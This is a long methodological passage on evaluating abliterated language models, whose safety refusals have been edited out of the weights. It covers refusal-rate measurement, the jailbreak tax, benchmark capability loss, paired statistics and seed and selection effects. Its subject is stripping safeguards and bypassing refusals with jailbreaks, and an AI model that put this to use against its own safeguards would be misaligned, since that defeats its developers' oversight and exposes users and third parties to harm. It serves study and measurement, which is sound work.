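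The kappa of 0.18 for the published variants is low partly because WildGuard classified few of their responses as refusals. But keyword matching flagged nearly 1,800 of the 7,776 responses, and WildGuard agreed on only about 300 of those. Checking only the first 100 tokens lowered the keyword rate to 17.3%, still nearly three times WildGuard's 6.4%. A variant's maker and an independent tester could therefore honestly report very different refusal rates for the same files if they used different methods.

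Nobody has published human labels for these edited models' responses, so the disagreement doesn't show which measure is right. Judge models did better in human-labelled studies of other responses, which makes 6.4% more plausible than 22.9%. But WildGuard tends to label refusals as compliance, so the true figure could be higher than 6.4%. A hand check cited by Young found that another language-model judge made the opposite error, counting too many refusals among answers with disclaimers.

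A second judge model provides some reassurance. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team, agreed with WildGuard at a kappa of 0.90 on the originals and 0.82 on Young's variants. But two models trained on similar material can make the same mistakes. WildGuard may also be connected to two of the tested originals, both OLMo models, because its developer also makes the OLMo models and trained them on about 50,000 prompts from the dataset behind WildGuard. The choice of judge changed the result only modestly here. After direction-based edits, the newer OLMo model refused 36.9 points more than the older one according to WildGuard and 32.3 points more according to Qwen3Guard.

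A human check can be small. Young recommends labelling a random sample of 100 responses on which the automatic methods disagree, plus 50 on which they agree, for each pair of models. If a method is wrong in about 10% of the disagreements, 100 labels would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points. The other 50 would help reveal errors that the methods share. If each response takes a minute to label, one person could label all 150 in two and a half hours.

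### Non-refusal and useful compliance

A variant that seldom refuses may still give unusable answers. For the edited versions of the eight larger models, Young examined the responses to harmful prompts that WildGuard had not labelled as refusals. The HarmBench classifier labelled 75.1% of them harmful, and WildGuard labelled 55.8% harmful. Depending on the classifier, between a quarter and nearly half of these apparently compliant responses were therefore not harmful.

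Some of those responses may be evasive or vague, and others may be sensible, safe answers to worrying questions. Neither classifier tests whether the content would work, so the share labeled harmful may include answers that wouldn't. That share is an upper limit on useful harmful answers only if the classifier has missed none of them.

Young's 512-token limit also cut off 65.8% of the non-refused responses across all 42 variants. Young calls these responses incomplete compliance, but the variants might have completed them with a higher limit. Testing whether a variant gives complete answers requires a limit high enough for the original model to complete comparable harmless tasks.

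A damaged model may produce degenerate responses, such as endless repetition or strings of random characters. These may contain no refusal phrases, so a keyword matcher would count them as compliant. Trained classifiers can't be relied on to catch them either. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that WildGuard performed poorly on garbled text when used alone, so it ran simple rule-based filters first and used WildGuard for the remaining cases. WildGuard was still needed because all 13 of the successful jailbreaks that the researchers verified by hand on one protected model were too subtle for the filters.

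Young used similar filters, which flag a response if it is empty, highly repetitive or full of unprintable characters. These filters also produce false alarms. One rule flagged 162 responses for long runs of a single character, but a second check cleared 119 of them, mostly because they contained coherent computer code with long constants or decorative lines. After this correction, at most 0.6% of the responses from any original model or any variant Young made were degenerate. Degenerate responses were therefore a minor problem in this study, but they could be a serious one in a heavily compressed copy like those that Patodiya found broken.

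A modified model may respond fluently and agree to a request but still be unable to carry it out. Young cites a study in which an edit based on a single refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while the score on a set of security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study, abliterated programming models agreed to harmful coding requests, but their success depended on their size. Equating compliance with capability would overstate what the models in both studies could do.

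### The jailbreak tax

The quality of an answer is easiest to measure when the correct answer is known, and harmful requests seldom have an answer key. Specialists can assess some responses, but they can't tell from a poor one whether the model lacks the knowledge or bypassing the refusal made the answer worse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse questions that are easy to grade.

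The researchers used school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. They made some models refuse questions on one of these subjects, through either a standing instruction or extra training. Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the school mathematics problems with the instruction and 95.5% with the training. The researchers then applied eight known jailbreaks, marked the answers and compared the results with those of the same model without the added refusals.

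A third design used a model's existing refusals. The researchers reworded school mathematics problems to mention dangerous objects, without changing the arithmetic, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the reworded problems. Because strange wording could itself cause mistakes, they also wrote versions about harmless oddities such as unicorns and potions, and kept a problem only if the model solved its harmless version. If the model then got the alarming version wrong, the arithmetic or the unusual setting was unlikely to be the cause.

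The jailbreak tax is the share of the baseline accuracy that disappears:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ baseline accuracy

If a model solves 90% of problems normally and 45% after a jailbreak, the tax is 50%, although accuracy has fallen by 45 percentage points. Accuracy after the jailbreak is calculated only on questions the model answered, so remaining refusals don't count as lost ability. But if the model still refused mainly the hardest questions, leaving them out would make its accuracy look too high. One passage in the paper defines a successful jailbreak as one that yields a correct answer. That would make the accuracy 100% by definition, so the formula makes sense only if any answer in the required format counts as a success.

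Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks with similar success in overcoming refusals had very different effects on accuracy. Some barely reduced it, while the worst removed up to 92% of a model's accuracy in mathematics. Because the best jailbreaks restored nearly all of the baseline accuracy, adding the refusals can't have destroyed much ability. The losses must have come mainly from how the other jailbreaks bypassed the refusals.

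The 92% is a maximum and shouldn't be taken as typical, particularly for newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) repeated this kind of test on more advanced models and found that the capability loss was much smaller in more capable models. One of the jailbreaks it tested caused a negligible loss.

Neither study gives a figure that applies to published variants. Most of the eight jailbreaks in the 2025 study change the prompt, which can distract a model or obscure the question. A variant receives the ordinary question, so any loss comes from its changed weights. Researchers could adapt the design by training an original to refuse harmless mathematics, removing that refusal with the editing method under study, and scoring the answers against those of the untouched original. The result would describe the editing method rather than any published variant. Comparing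 a published variant with its original on ordinary tasks that both models answer is easier, but it does not measure the quality of answers that the original would have withheld.

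## Measuring capability loss

When developers say a modified model is as capable as the original, they usually mean that the two scored about the same on a few public benchmarks. How well those scores support the claim depends on what the benchmarks cover and whether they have enough questions to reveal a loss.

### What the common benchmarks test

The table describes six benchmarks that often appear in reports on altered models.

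| Benchmark | Task | What counts as correct | Questions in the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | The right one of four options | About 14,000 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions in 14 subject areas | The right one of up to ten options | About 12,000 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic | The right final number | 1,319 |
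| IFEval | Requests with checkable instructions, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas | A response that follows every instruction | 541 |
| HumanEval | Writing a short Python function from a description | Code that passes a set of automatic tests | 164 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that many people answer with the same misconception | A higher probability for true answers than for false ones | 817 |

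The TruthfulQA row is for the multiple-choice version of the test, in which the model writes nothing. The testing software compares the probabilities the model assigns to true and false answers. A lower score means the model favors misconceptions more among the listed answers, which is not quite the same as giving more false answers in conversation.

### One protocol for both models

A maker can save time by testing only the variant and using the developer's published benchmark scores for the original, but the comparison can mislead if the two models were tested differently. *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, Abliterlitics' self-published comparison of 12 variants of one Google model, reports a score of 50.0% on MMLU-Pro for the original. Abliterlitics warns that its multiple-choice scores are roughly 25 points below Google's because Google let the model reason before it answered, while Abliterlitics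 compared the probabilities of the options directly. Someone who tested an undamaged variant by Abliterlitics' method and compared the result with Google's figure would report a large loss that the alteration did not cause.

Scores also depend on less visible choices, such as how the GSM8K software finds the final number in a model's working. Young's 2025 comparison accepted the number only in a prescribed format, so a variant that solved a problem but presented the answer differently would get no credit. Young's 2026 study used a more flexible rule.

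Errors in the testing software can change scores more than any edit does. In the 2026 study, Young also used MBPP, a set of 500 short Python tasks. One version of a widely used evaluation tool dropped the first word of every program the models wrote, so they scored zero. After Young fixed the fault and rescored the saved responses, one original model scored 77.6%. A score of zero is easy to notice, but a fault that lowered scores by a few points, and only in the variant's run, would look like damage from the edit.

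Both models therefore need the same questions, scoring rule and software version, as well as the matched templates and settings described earlier. Keeping the raw responses lets a tester correct a scoring error without running the models again.

### Points and retention

Makers report losses in two ways that are easy to confuse:

change in points = variant's score − original's score

retention = variant's score ÷ original's score

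In Young's 2025 comparison, one variant scored 52.08% on GSM8K, against 70.89% for its original. The same result can be reported as a fall of 18.81 percentage points, a fall of 26.5% relative to the original's score, or a retention of 73.5% of that score.

Which of two losses looks worse can depend on whether they are measured in percentage points or as a share of the original model's score. A variant in Young's 2026 study fell from 44.0% to 30.8% on MBPP. This loss of 13.2 points is smaller than a loss of 18.81 points, but it is 30% of the original model's score.

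Retention can understate damage on multiple-choice tests because a model gets some answers right by guessing. The most damaged variant in the Abliterlitics comparison scored 27.6% on MMLU-Pro, which is 55% of the original's 50.0%. Random guessing among ten options would score about 10%, so the variant kept only about 44% of the original's advantage over guessing.

When scores are high, retention can obscure a large increase in errors. If the original model solves 96% of the problems and its variant solves 92%, the variant retains almost 96% of the original's score but makes twice as many mistakes. A model card that gives both raw scores lets readers calculate either measure.

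### Measured losses in edited models

Young (2025) compared four abliteration tools on 16 models with roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters. One tool worked on all 16 models and another on only five. Benchmarking took 4 to 6 hours on a graphics processor for each 7-billion-parameter model, and only three of the 16 models had scores from both before and after editing. The table gives the changes in GSM8K score for those three, in percentage points.

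| Original | Original's score | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.58% | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.52% | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.89% | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |

The largest fall and the only rise both came from the same original model, edited with different tools. Calling the model fragile, or saying that abliteration harms mathematics, would describe this result poorly. Averages also obscure it, because a single bad edit moved Tool A's average change from −2.31 to −7.81 points.

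Young concluded that mathematical reasoning is the ability most sensitive to abliteration and suggested that it may share internal components with refusal. Scores on the other two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene), changed less. But most of the evidence comes from a single variant, and because it was scored under the strict rule, it may have lost some points for correct answers in the wrong format.

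Among the 42 variants in Young's 2026 study, the largest losses were in programming. Only four variants lost more than 5 points on a programming benchmark (HumanEval or MBPP), and none lost that much on MMLU-Pro, IFEval or GSM8K. Scores on GSM8K, which tests mathematics, changed by between −4.0 and +1.2 points. Young also rejected any edit that shifted the first token's probabilities beyond a set limit, which may be one reason the newer study had no GSM8K loss as large as 18.81 points.

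The average change over the five benchmarks ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. The variant at −4.2 lost 13.2 points on MBPP and no more than 3.7 on any other benchmark, so its average understates the loss in programming and overstates the loss elsewhere. The variant at +0.9 still refused 52.6% of the harmful prompts, compared with 72.1% for its original model. An edit that leaves most refusals in place has less opportunity to damage other abilities, so a capability score is hard to interpret without the refusal rate of the same model files.

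Young's four control models, made with a corrected version of one editing method, all refused less than the uncorrected versions, but two of them lost a lot of ability. The worst, made from Gemma 4 31B, changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| HumanEval | −53.0 |
| MBPP | −33.6 |
| IFEval | −10.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | −9.7 |
| Average of all five | −21.4 |

The average implies that GSM8K, the fifth benchmark, moved by less than one point. A tester who ran only GSM8K would have approved a model that had lost more than half of its HumanEval score. The original model solved 96.6% of the GSM8K problems, which may be too easy to reveal damage in a model that strong. The control also stayed within Young's limit on first-token KL divergence, which automated tools report in place of capability tests. The other badly affected control, made from OLMo 2, lost 8.1 points on average.

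### How large a difference has to be

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a benchmark score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a proportion and n is the number of questions. A score of 70% on the 1,319 GSM8K problems has a standard error of about 1.3 points. In the 2025 comparison, Young reports standard errors of 1.23 to 1.38 points for GSM8K and about 0.4 points for MMLU, which has roughly ten times as many questions.

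The difference between two scores includes the error in both. If the scores are independent and each has a standard error of 1.3 points, the standard error of their difference is √(1.3² + 1.3²), or about 1.8 points. Suppose a variant scores 2 points below its original. The 95% confidence interval for the true change then runs from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 1.6. Because this interval includes zero as well as sizable losses, the tester can't conclude either that the variant lost capability or that it didn't.

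By this standard, the fall of 18.81 points in the 2025 comparison is about ten standard errors, too large to be noise. The fall of 4.47 points is a little over two standard errors, which suggests a real loss, but the evidence is weaker because this is one of nine comparisons. None of the other seven changes, including the gain of 1.51 points, is distinguishable from noise.

On a smaller benchmark, the difference between two scores must be larger to be distinguishable from chance. HumanEval has 164 tasks, so each is worth 0.6 points, and the standard error of a single score in Young's 2026 study reached 3.9 points. All four edited versions of Olmo 3.1 scored higher on HumanEval than the original, by 1.2 to 4.9 points. This is weak evidence that removing refusals improves programming, because the largest gain is only eight tasks and all four comparisons use the same original score. If that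 score was unusually low, every edited version would look better.

Repeating a test on the same questions doesn't remove this uncertainty. When Abliterlitics reran some of its multiple-choice tests, the scores agreed to within 0.51 points. This shows that the software gives stable results on those questions, but not how the models would do on other questions of the same kind.

### Why paired tests are sharper

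The original model and its variant answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for the original is usually hard for the variant. The calculation for independent scores does not account for this. A paired test does, by using only the questions on which the two models' results differ.

Suppose an original model solves 923 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems (70.0%) and a variant solves 897 (68.0%). The invented results below show how their answers might compare.

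| | Variant correct | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original correct | 877 | 46 |
| Original wrong | 20 | 376 |

The models differ on 66 problems. If the edit had made no difference to ability, each of those problems would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least as uneven as 46 to 20 would occur only about once in 500 tries. This calculation is called McNemar's test. The standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points instead of 1.8, and the 95% interval for the loss runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points. The 2-point fall, which could not be distinguished from noise before, is now well established.

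The benefit depends on how closely the models agree. If the original had solved 126 problems that the variant missed, and the variant had solved 100 that the original missed, the scores would still be 70.0% and 68.0%, but the interval would run from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.3. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the two scores on a model card. They need the result for each problem, or at least the number that only the original solved and the number that only the variant solved.

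Pairing more than halved the margin of error in Young's refusal data. The two unedited OLMo models' refusal rates differed by 0.8 points over 972 harmful prompts. The margin of error was 1.4 points with pairing, but would be about 3.3 if the rates were treated as independent. For capability, Young applied paired tests only to the four controls. The small changes in the 42 main variants therefore apply only to the questions tested and don't establish that any one variant gained or lost ability.

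A paired test also doesn't correct for the number of comparisons. Testing 42 variants on five benchmarks makes 210 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about ten would look significant even if no edit had any effect. A tester who reports many comparisons should use a stricter threshold, as Young did for the controls.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

A reasoning model can also fail by never reaching an answer. It may repeat the same steps until it hits the output limit, and the scoring software then records an empty response as wrong. Endless reasoning therefore lowers the score in the same way as an arithmetic mistake, although the two are different faults.

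Abliterlitics separated them by giving all 13 models the full GSM8K test with reasoning turned on and counting the empty responses. The three resulting figures are related by a simple formula:

headline score = share of questions answered × accuracy on answered questions

One variant left 6.9% of the problems unanswered and solved 89.6% of the rest. Its overall score is therefore 0.931 × 89.6%, or 83.4%. The table compares it with the original model and two variants that often failed to finish.

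| Model | Headline score | Empty | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 7.6% | 88.7% |
| Variant with the highest headline score | 83.4% | 6.9% | 89.6% |
| Variant with only 12 edited tensors | 66.9% | 24.0% | 88.0% |
| Variant with the lowest headline score | 53.1% | 38.2% | 86.0% |

The variant with 12 edited tensors scored 15.1 points below the original. It would have scored about 81.3% if it had left as few answers empty as the original did, so unfinished answers account for more than 14 of the 15.1 lost points.

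Abliterlitics concludes that this variant's mathematical ability is intact and that only the stability of its reasoning suffered. That is plausible, but accuracy on answered questions can overstate ability. If the variant got stuck mostly on the hardest problems, its accuracy was calculated on an easier set. Comparing the two models on the problems that both answered would be fairer. The headline score is the better guide to what users will get, since they don't benefit from an ability that produces no answer. Separating unanswered questions from wrong answers helps explain that score.

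The variant that beat the original led by 1.4 points, which is about one standard error if the scores are independent, and left nine fewer of the 1,319 problems empty. Abliterlitics describes it as reasoning more reliably than the original, but its lead needs the same caution as any other small difference.

Young's 2026 study would not have detected any of this because it tested every model with reasoning turned off. A variant of a reasoning model could pass all five benchmarks and still loop endlessly in the mode that most people use. Young also allowed only 512 tokens for a GSM8K answer, so a variant that had become wordier than its original could lose points by reaching the limit before it finished.

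### Losses that an average hides

Abliterlitics ran 13 tasks on each model and found that losses varied widely between tasks. One variant lost only 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro but 16.9 on a small test of recognising sarcasm. The most damaged variant lost 22.4 points on MMLU-Pro and 11.3 on IFEval, but only 0.5 on HellaSwag. Its maker could truthfully report almost no loss by testing only on HellaSwag, which asks questions about everyday situations.

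TruthfulQA was the only benchmark in the published table on which all 12 variants scored lower than the original, by between 1.6 and 17.2 points. The smallest drop could be noise on its own, but noise is a less likely explanation for drops in all 12, even though the variants share an original and several come from related tools. Arditi and colleagues also noticed lower TruthfulQA scores when they introduced the technique in 2024. Neither of Young's studies included the benchmark, so the small average losses they report don't cover an ability that abliteration may affect fairly consistently.

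The reason is unsettled. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories or health myths, and an edit that makes a model less cautious on these subjects may also make it less accurate. The edit might instead make the model more willing to accept whatever a question assumes. Only this second effect would be expected to extend to questions far from any sensitive subject.

Where an edit falls seems to matter more for capability loss than how many weights it changes, although makers sometimes cite an edit's small size as a sign that it is safe. Of the ten full abliterations that Abliterlitics examined, the smallest edit changed 12 tensors, under 2% of the model. That variant lost 14.3 points on TruthfulQA and left almost a quarter of the GSM8K problems unfinished. Another variant changed 329 tensors and lost 5.1 points on TruthfulQA.

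### What short benchmarks miss

The benchmarks in these comparisons consist of separate, mostly short tasks with known answers. None requires a model to search the web, run a program and correct it, or keep track of a project over many steps. Young lists long documents, specialist knowledge and extended conversations among the things the 2025 comparison did not cover.

Long tasks matter because small losses can accumulate. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each of which must succeed. A model that completes each step 99% of the time finishes the task about 61% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes only about 36% of the time. The example understates real completion rates because it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. A loss of one percentage point per step is too small for most of these benchmarks to detect, but it could be obvious to someone using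 the variant as an agent.

Accuracy scores also don't measure calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A modified model could answer as many questions correctly as the original but state much higher confidence in its wrong answers.

In Fafuła's stock-market experiment, the modified models bet on a rise more often than the originals and also stated different levels of confidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, average stated confidence fell by 0.008 in the Gemma variant and rose by 0.109 in the Qwen variant. The original Qwen model was already overconfident, because it almost always stated a confidence above 0.60 although no model predicted the market better than a coin toss, and the edit made it more overconfident.

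The modified models also used fewer terms for risk, doubt and uncertainty in the sentence they had to write criticising each decision. The rate per 100 words fell from 3.68 to 2.73 in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen, while concessions such as "although" became more common. The Qwen variant chose a one-week horizon for about 55% of its bets, compared with about 95% for the original.

A capability test would have detected almost none of this. All four models answered in the required format every time, and the two Qwen models scored the same on each of Fafuła's instruction-following checks. The direction of a stock over one week is close to random, so the variants could not have become much worse at predicting it.

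The greater optimism is the best supported of these effects. Fafuła predicted it in writing before collecting the data, and it appeared both in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell. The result on wording is weaker because Fafuła finalized the word list after the run. Together, the results show that an edit aimed at refusals can change decisions unrelated to refusing. They don't show that abliteration makes models optimistic in general, because they all come from one maker's variants, on one task, in Polish, with the models playing one role.

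### Claims of lossless alteration

According to Fafuła, makers advertise abliteration as surgery that removes refusals and changes nothing else. Taken literally, the claim is false for both variants in the stock-market experiment and, given the TruthfulQA results, doubtful for many others.

It is often reasonable to make the more modest claim that a variant does about as well as its original on common benchmarks. In Young's 2026 study, 38 of the 42 variants lost no more than 5 points on any of the five tests. Of the eight variants by other makers that Young tested, four refused less than Young's best edit of the same original, and their average scores were within 1 point of the original's. Removing most refusals therefore does not have to reduce measurable ability much, at least on short tasks with reasoning turned off.

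Even careful testers can overstate how much capability a variant has kept. Abliterlitics describes one variant's capability as "fully preserved", with every loss within 1.8 points, but its own table shows a 3.6-point drop on TruthfulQA. It also tested the variant as a small add-on file loaded alongside the original model. Those scores don't describe the merged version that the maker also published, in which rounding had erased the edit, according to Abliterlitics' own analysis.

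Most model cards that report no loss show only that the tester didn't find one, not that there was none. A tester who compares two GSM8K scores as independent results has an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of about 5 points. On HumanEval, which has 164 tasks, the loss has to be about 11 points for the same chance of detection if the models solve around 85% of the tasks. A variant could therefore lose a noticeable part of its programming ability and still show "no significant difference".

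To make a claim the data can support, a maker can choose a tolerable loss before the test and then check whether the whole interval stays within it. In the invented GSM8K example, the paired interval ran from a loss of 0.8 points to a loss of 3.2. The maker could then say that the variant lost less than 4 points on this test, but could not call the modification lossless.

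## Comparing one variant with another

Suppose two developers have each modified the same model. The model card for variant A lists 3 refusals in 100 prompts, and the card for variant B lists 0 in 52. Nobody has tested the two variants together, so a reader can compare them only by these counts, and B appears to refuse less.

### Confidence intervals for the two rates

The standard error formula used earlier for benchmark scores does not work for card B. Because the refusal rate is zero, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though 52 prompts had proved that the variant never refuses. The formula relies on an approximation based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. A rate of 100% causes the same problem. In an example from *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors,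 the rate is 100% on 180 prompts, and the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%. An interval devised by the statistician Edwin Wilson in 1927 runs from 97.9% to 100% for the same result.

*CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, writes out Wilson's formula:

limits = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √((p(1 − p) + z²/(4n)) ÷ n)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For card A, the part before the ± sign is 0.0492, the part after it is 0.0386, and the divisor is 1.038, so the limits are 1.0% and 8.5%. For card B, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z² ÷ (n + z²), or 3.84 ÷ 55.84, which is 6.9%.

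Other methods would give similar intervals. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which avoids approximation, is 0.6% to 8.5% for A and 0% to 6.8% for B. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on small tests and chose Wilson's for yes-or-no outcomes. The confidence level matters more than the method. *CogniLoad* uses 90% error bars, and at that level B's upper limit would fall from 6.9% to 4.9% on the same data.

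The two intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't show whether the rates differ. Comparing the rates directly, by combining the two Wilson intervals, puts A's refusal rate between 4.2 percentage points below B's and 8.5 points above it. If both variants were equally likely to refuse and 3 refusals fell at random among the 152 responses, all 3 would come from A about 28% of the time.

Separating such low rates would take much larger tests. A tester would need about 770 prompts for each variant to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 3% from a true rate of 1%, or somewhat fewer if both variants answered the same prompts. Miller noted in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that most question-and-answer evaluations of language models came without error bars, and none of the makers' reports described earlier gives a margin of error for its refusal rate.

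### What the intervals leave out

A Wilson interval accounts only for random variation from sampling prompts from one pool, so it doesn't cover differences between two makers' tests, including their use of different pools.

Suppose maker A took 100 prompts from an abliteration tool's development set, counted refusals by keyword matching and ran the model at 16 bits. Maker B wrote 52 prompts by hand, used a judge model and ran the model at 4 bits. In the studies described above, each of these differences has changed refusal rates by more than 8 points, while the rates on the two cards differ by only 3. Rates near zero have less room to change, so the effects on A and B may be smaller, but readers can't tell from the cards how large they are.

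Young found a real case of this. The maker of one published variant listed 0 refusals in 100 prompts, which gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 3.7%. Young ran the variant on 972 held-out harmful prompts, and the judge model labelled 26.4% of the responses as refusals. The maker may have counted correctly, since both the prompts and the labelling could differ. The interval applies only to prompts like the maker's, labelled the same way, which is a narrower scope than most readers of the card would have assumed.

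A reader can still conclude from cards A and B that each variant probably refuses fewer than about one in ten prompts of the kind its maker used, going by that maker's labels. If the cards also say that the original refused, for example, 80 of the 100 prompts and 45 of the 52, then both alterations removed most of the refusals that their makers tested for. Without the original's counts, the reader can't tell whether they did, because the original may have seldom refused those prompts. Either way, the cards don't show which variant refuses less, or that the two refuse equally often.

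### Running the same method twice

Comparing methods of alteration is harder than comparing individual files, because the same method can produce quite different variants from one run to the next. An automated abliteration tool tries many candidate edits, choosing the early ones at random and later ones partly at random. A number called the seed determines the random choices, so changing it makes the tool try different edits even when the method, prompts and settings stay the same.

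Young repeated the search with a second seed for five methods on each of two small Qwen models. The held-out refusal rate changed significantly in all ten combinations, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. In three of the ten, the second run also used a smaller batch size because the computer had run out of memory, so the seed may not account for the whole change.

The tool's own refusal counts also differed between runs. In the most extreme case, the model refused 55 of 100 development prompts with the edit selected in one run and 20 with the edit selected in the other. A maker who had run the tool once could have published either figure in good faith. The paired variants also tended to refuse different prompts. Cohen's kappa for their agreement on which prompts to refuse ranged from 0.08, barely above chance, to 0.79.

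To turn such changes into a yardstick, Young calculated a run-to-run standard deviation:

σ = √(sum of squared changes ÷ (2 × number of pairs))

This gave a standard deviation of 9.2 points, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 16.1. If two variants come from separate runs, the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times as large, or 12.9 points. Young treated differences above twice that, 25.9 points, as too large for the seed to explain. Only 5 of the 16 differences between older and newer models in the main study exceeded that threshold, although 12 were statistically significant when Young allowed only for the choice of prompts.

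The yardstick is rough because it comes from language models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and Young applied it to models with 22 to 32 billion, each edited once per method. A constant 9.2 points also makes little sense for a variant that refuses 3% of prompts, because its rate can't fall by 9 points. Young therefore tried a second statistical model, in which the variation shrinks as the refusal rate approaches 0% or 100%. Both statistical models fitted the ten repeated cases about equally well, but only 1 of the 16 differences passed under the second.

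For a variant that refuses 3% of prompts, the second model implies a run-to-run standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Even if makers A and B had used identical tests, a 3-point gap between their cards could easily come from the seed. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to credit either maker's method, but not to someone choosing between the two published files, whose weights are fixed.

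One result per method is therefore not enough to rank methods in general. Large gaps are more likely than small ones to reflect the methods rather than the seed. Across the two runs, which used different seeds, the choice of method accounted for 94% of the variance in refusal rates on one small model and 88% on the other. On the older model, first-run refusal rates were 4.7%, 12.2%, 13.8%, 20.6% and 52.6%. The lowest and highest rates probably reflect the methods, but the order of the middle three could easily change with another seed.

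Comparisons between models depended more on the seed. With the first seed, an optimisation-based method left 14.2 points more refusal on the newer small model than on the older one, but with the second seed the difference was zero. Anyone who already has the hardware can repeat a search fairly quickly. On the larger models, Young's searches took a median of 18 minutes with the direction-based methods and 81 minutes with the optimisation-based one, on a single data-centre processor.

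### The best of many candidates

Selection always biases the results in the maker's favour. If a tool tries 100 edits and keeps the one with the fewest refusals on a set of prompts, that low count is probably due partly to the edit and partly to chance, and the part due to chance won't carry over to other prompts.

Card A's result could have arisen this way. Suppose that 100 candidate edits would each refuse 10% of requests in the long run, and that chance decides separately for each candidate which of 100 prompts it refuses. The chance that a given candidate refuses 3 or fewer is under 1%, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 54%. A maker who selected a candidate with 3 refusals would report a rate of 3% for a variant whose true rate is 10%, and the Wilson interval of 1.0% to 8.5% would exclude the true rate. Real candidates differ in quality and share the same prompts,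 so the actual bias will usually be smaller, but no interval computed from the selected candidate's count corrects for it.

Young's data show a slight sign of such luck even on the same prompts. When Young rescored 46 exported variants on the development prompts used to select them, 27 had more refusals than the search had recorded, 9 had the same number and 10 had fewer. The median rise was only one refusal in 100. Differences in hardware and in how the software applied the edit explain why the counts changed, but selection would explain why most of them rose.

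The correlation of 0.77 reported earlier between development and held-out refusal has a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.87. Development counts indicate large differences between variants fairly well but small ones poorly. In 3 of the 16 comparisons between an older and a newer large model, the development count moved in one direction and the held-out rate moved significantly in the other. With the pair of small models, all five methods left fewer refusals on the newer model by development count, but more by held-out rate.

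Selection can't explain all of these reversals, because the labelling method changed along with the prompts. An edited version of the newer Gemma model had 28 keyword refusals on 100 development prompts. On the held-out prompts, its refusal rate was 22.3% by keyword matching and 0.6% by the judge model. The rate fell by about 6 points when the prompts changed and by more than 21 points when the labelling changed. Selection would also have made the held-out result worse than the development result, but it was better.

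Readers who scan many model cards for the lowest refusal count are also selecting a variant. Even if every maker reported honestly on fresh prompts, the top variant would rank first partly by luck. Whether the maker or the reader selects the variant, it needs a new test on held-out prompts.

### Refusal and capability as two axes

Neither card reports capability, and a model that has stopped working properly can easily have a low refusal rate. A comparison therefore needs two measurements for each variant. A tester can plot them as a point, with refusal or compliance on one axis and the change in capability on the other.

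For someone who wants fewer refusals and no loss of ability, one variant dominates another if it does at least as well on both axes and better on at least one. Abliterlitics compared 12 variants of one Google model using the same tests. One variant complied with 67.0% of 400 HarmBench requests and lost 22.4 points on MMLU-Pro, while another complied with 72.5% and lost 0.2 points. The second dominates the first, so anyone with those two aims would prefer it, however much importance they gave to each.

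Seven of the 12 variants are dominated in this way by at least one other. The remaining five form a Pareto front, along which variants that comply with more requests also lose more ability. For example, one variant complied with 89.8% of requests and lost 5.6 points on MMLU-Pro, while another complied with 85.8% and lost 2.0. Which of the two is better depends on how much the user values compliance relative to ability.

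That choice is implicit in a single combined score. For example, a leaderboard might subtract a penalty from the compliance percentage for every point lost on MMLU-Pro. The table applies five different penalties to the five undominated variants.

| Complied with | Change in MMLU-Pro (points) | Score, penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 7 | Penalty 10 | Penalty 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89.8% | −5.6 | 84.2 | 78.6 | 50.6 | 33.8 | −22.2 |
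| 85.8% | −2.0 | 83.8 | 81.8 | 71.8 | 65.8 | 45.8 |
| 81.0% | −1.3 | 79.7 | 78.4 | 71.9 | 68.0 | 55.0 |
| 72.5% | −0.2 | 72.3 | 72.1 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 68.5 |
| 68.8% | 0.0 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |

Each of the five variants ranks first under one of the penalties. Abliterlitics names the variant with 85.8% compliance as the best overall trade. If these two measurements were all that counted, this choice would imply a penalty between about 1.1 and 6.9. That preference is reasonable, but readers with a different one should choose differently, and they need both measurements to do so.

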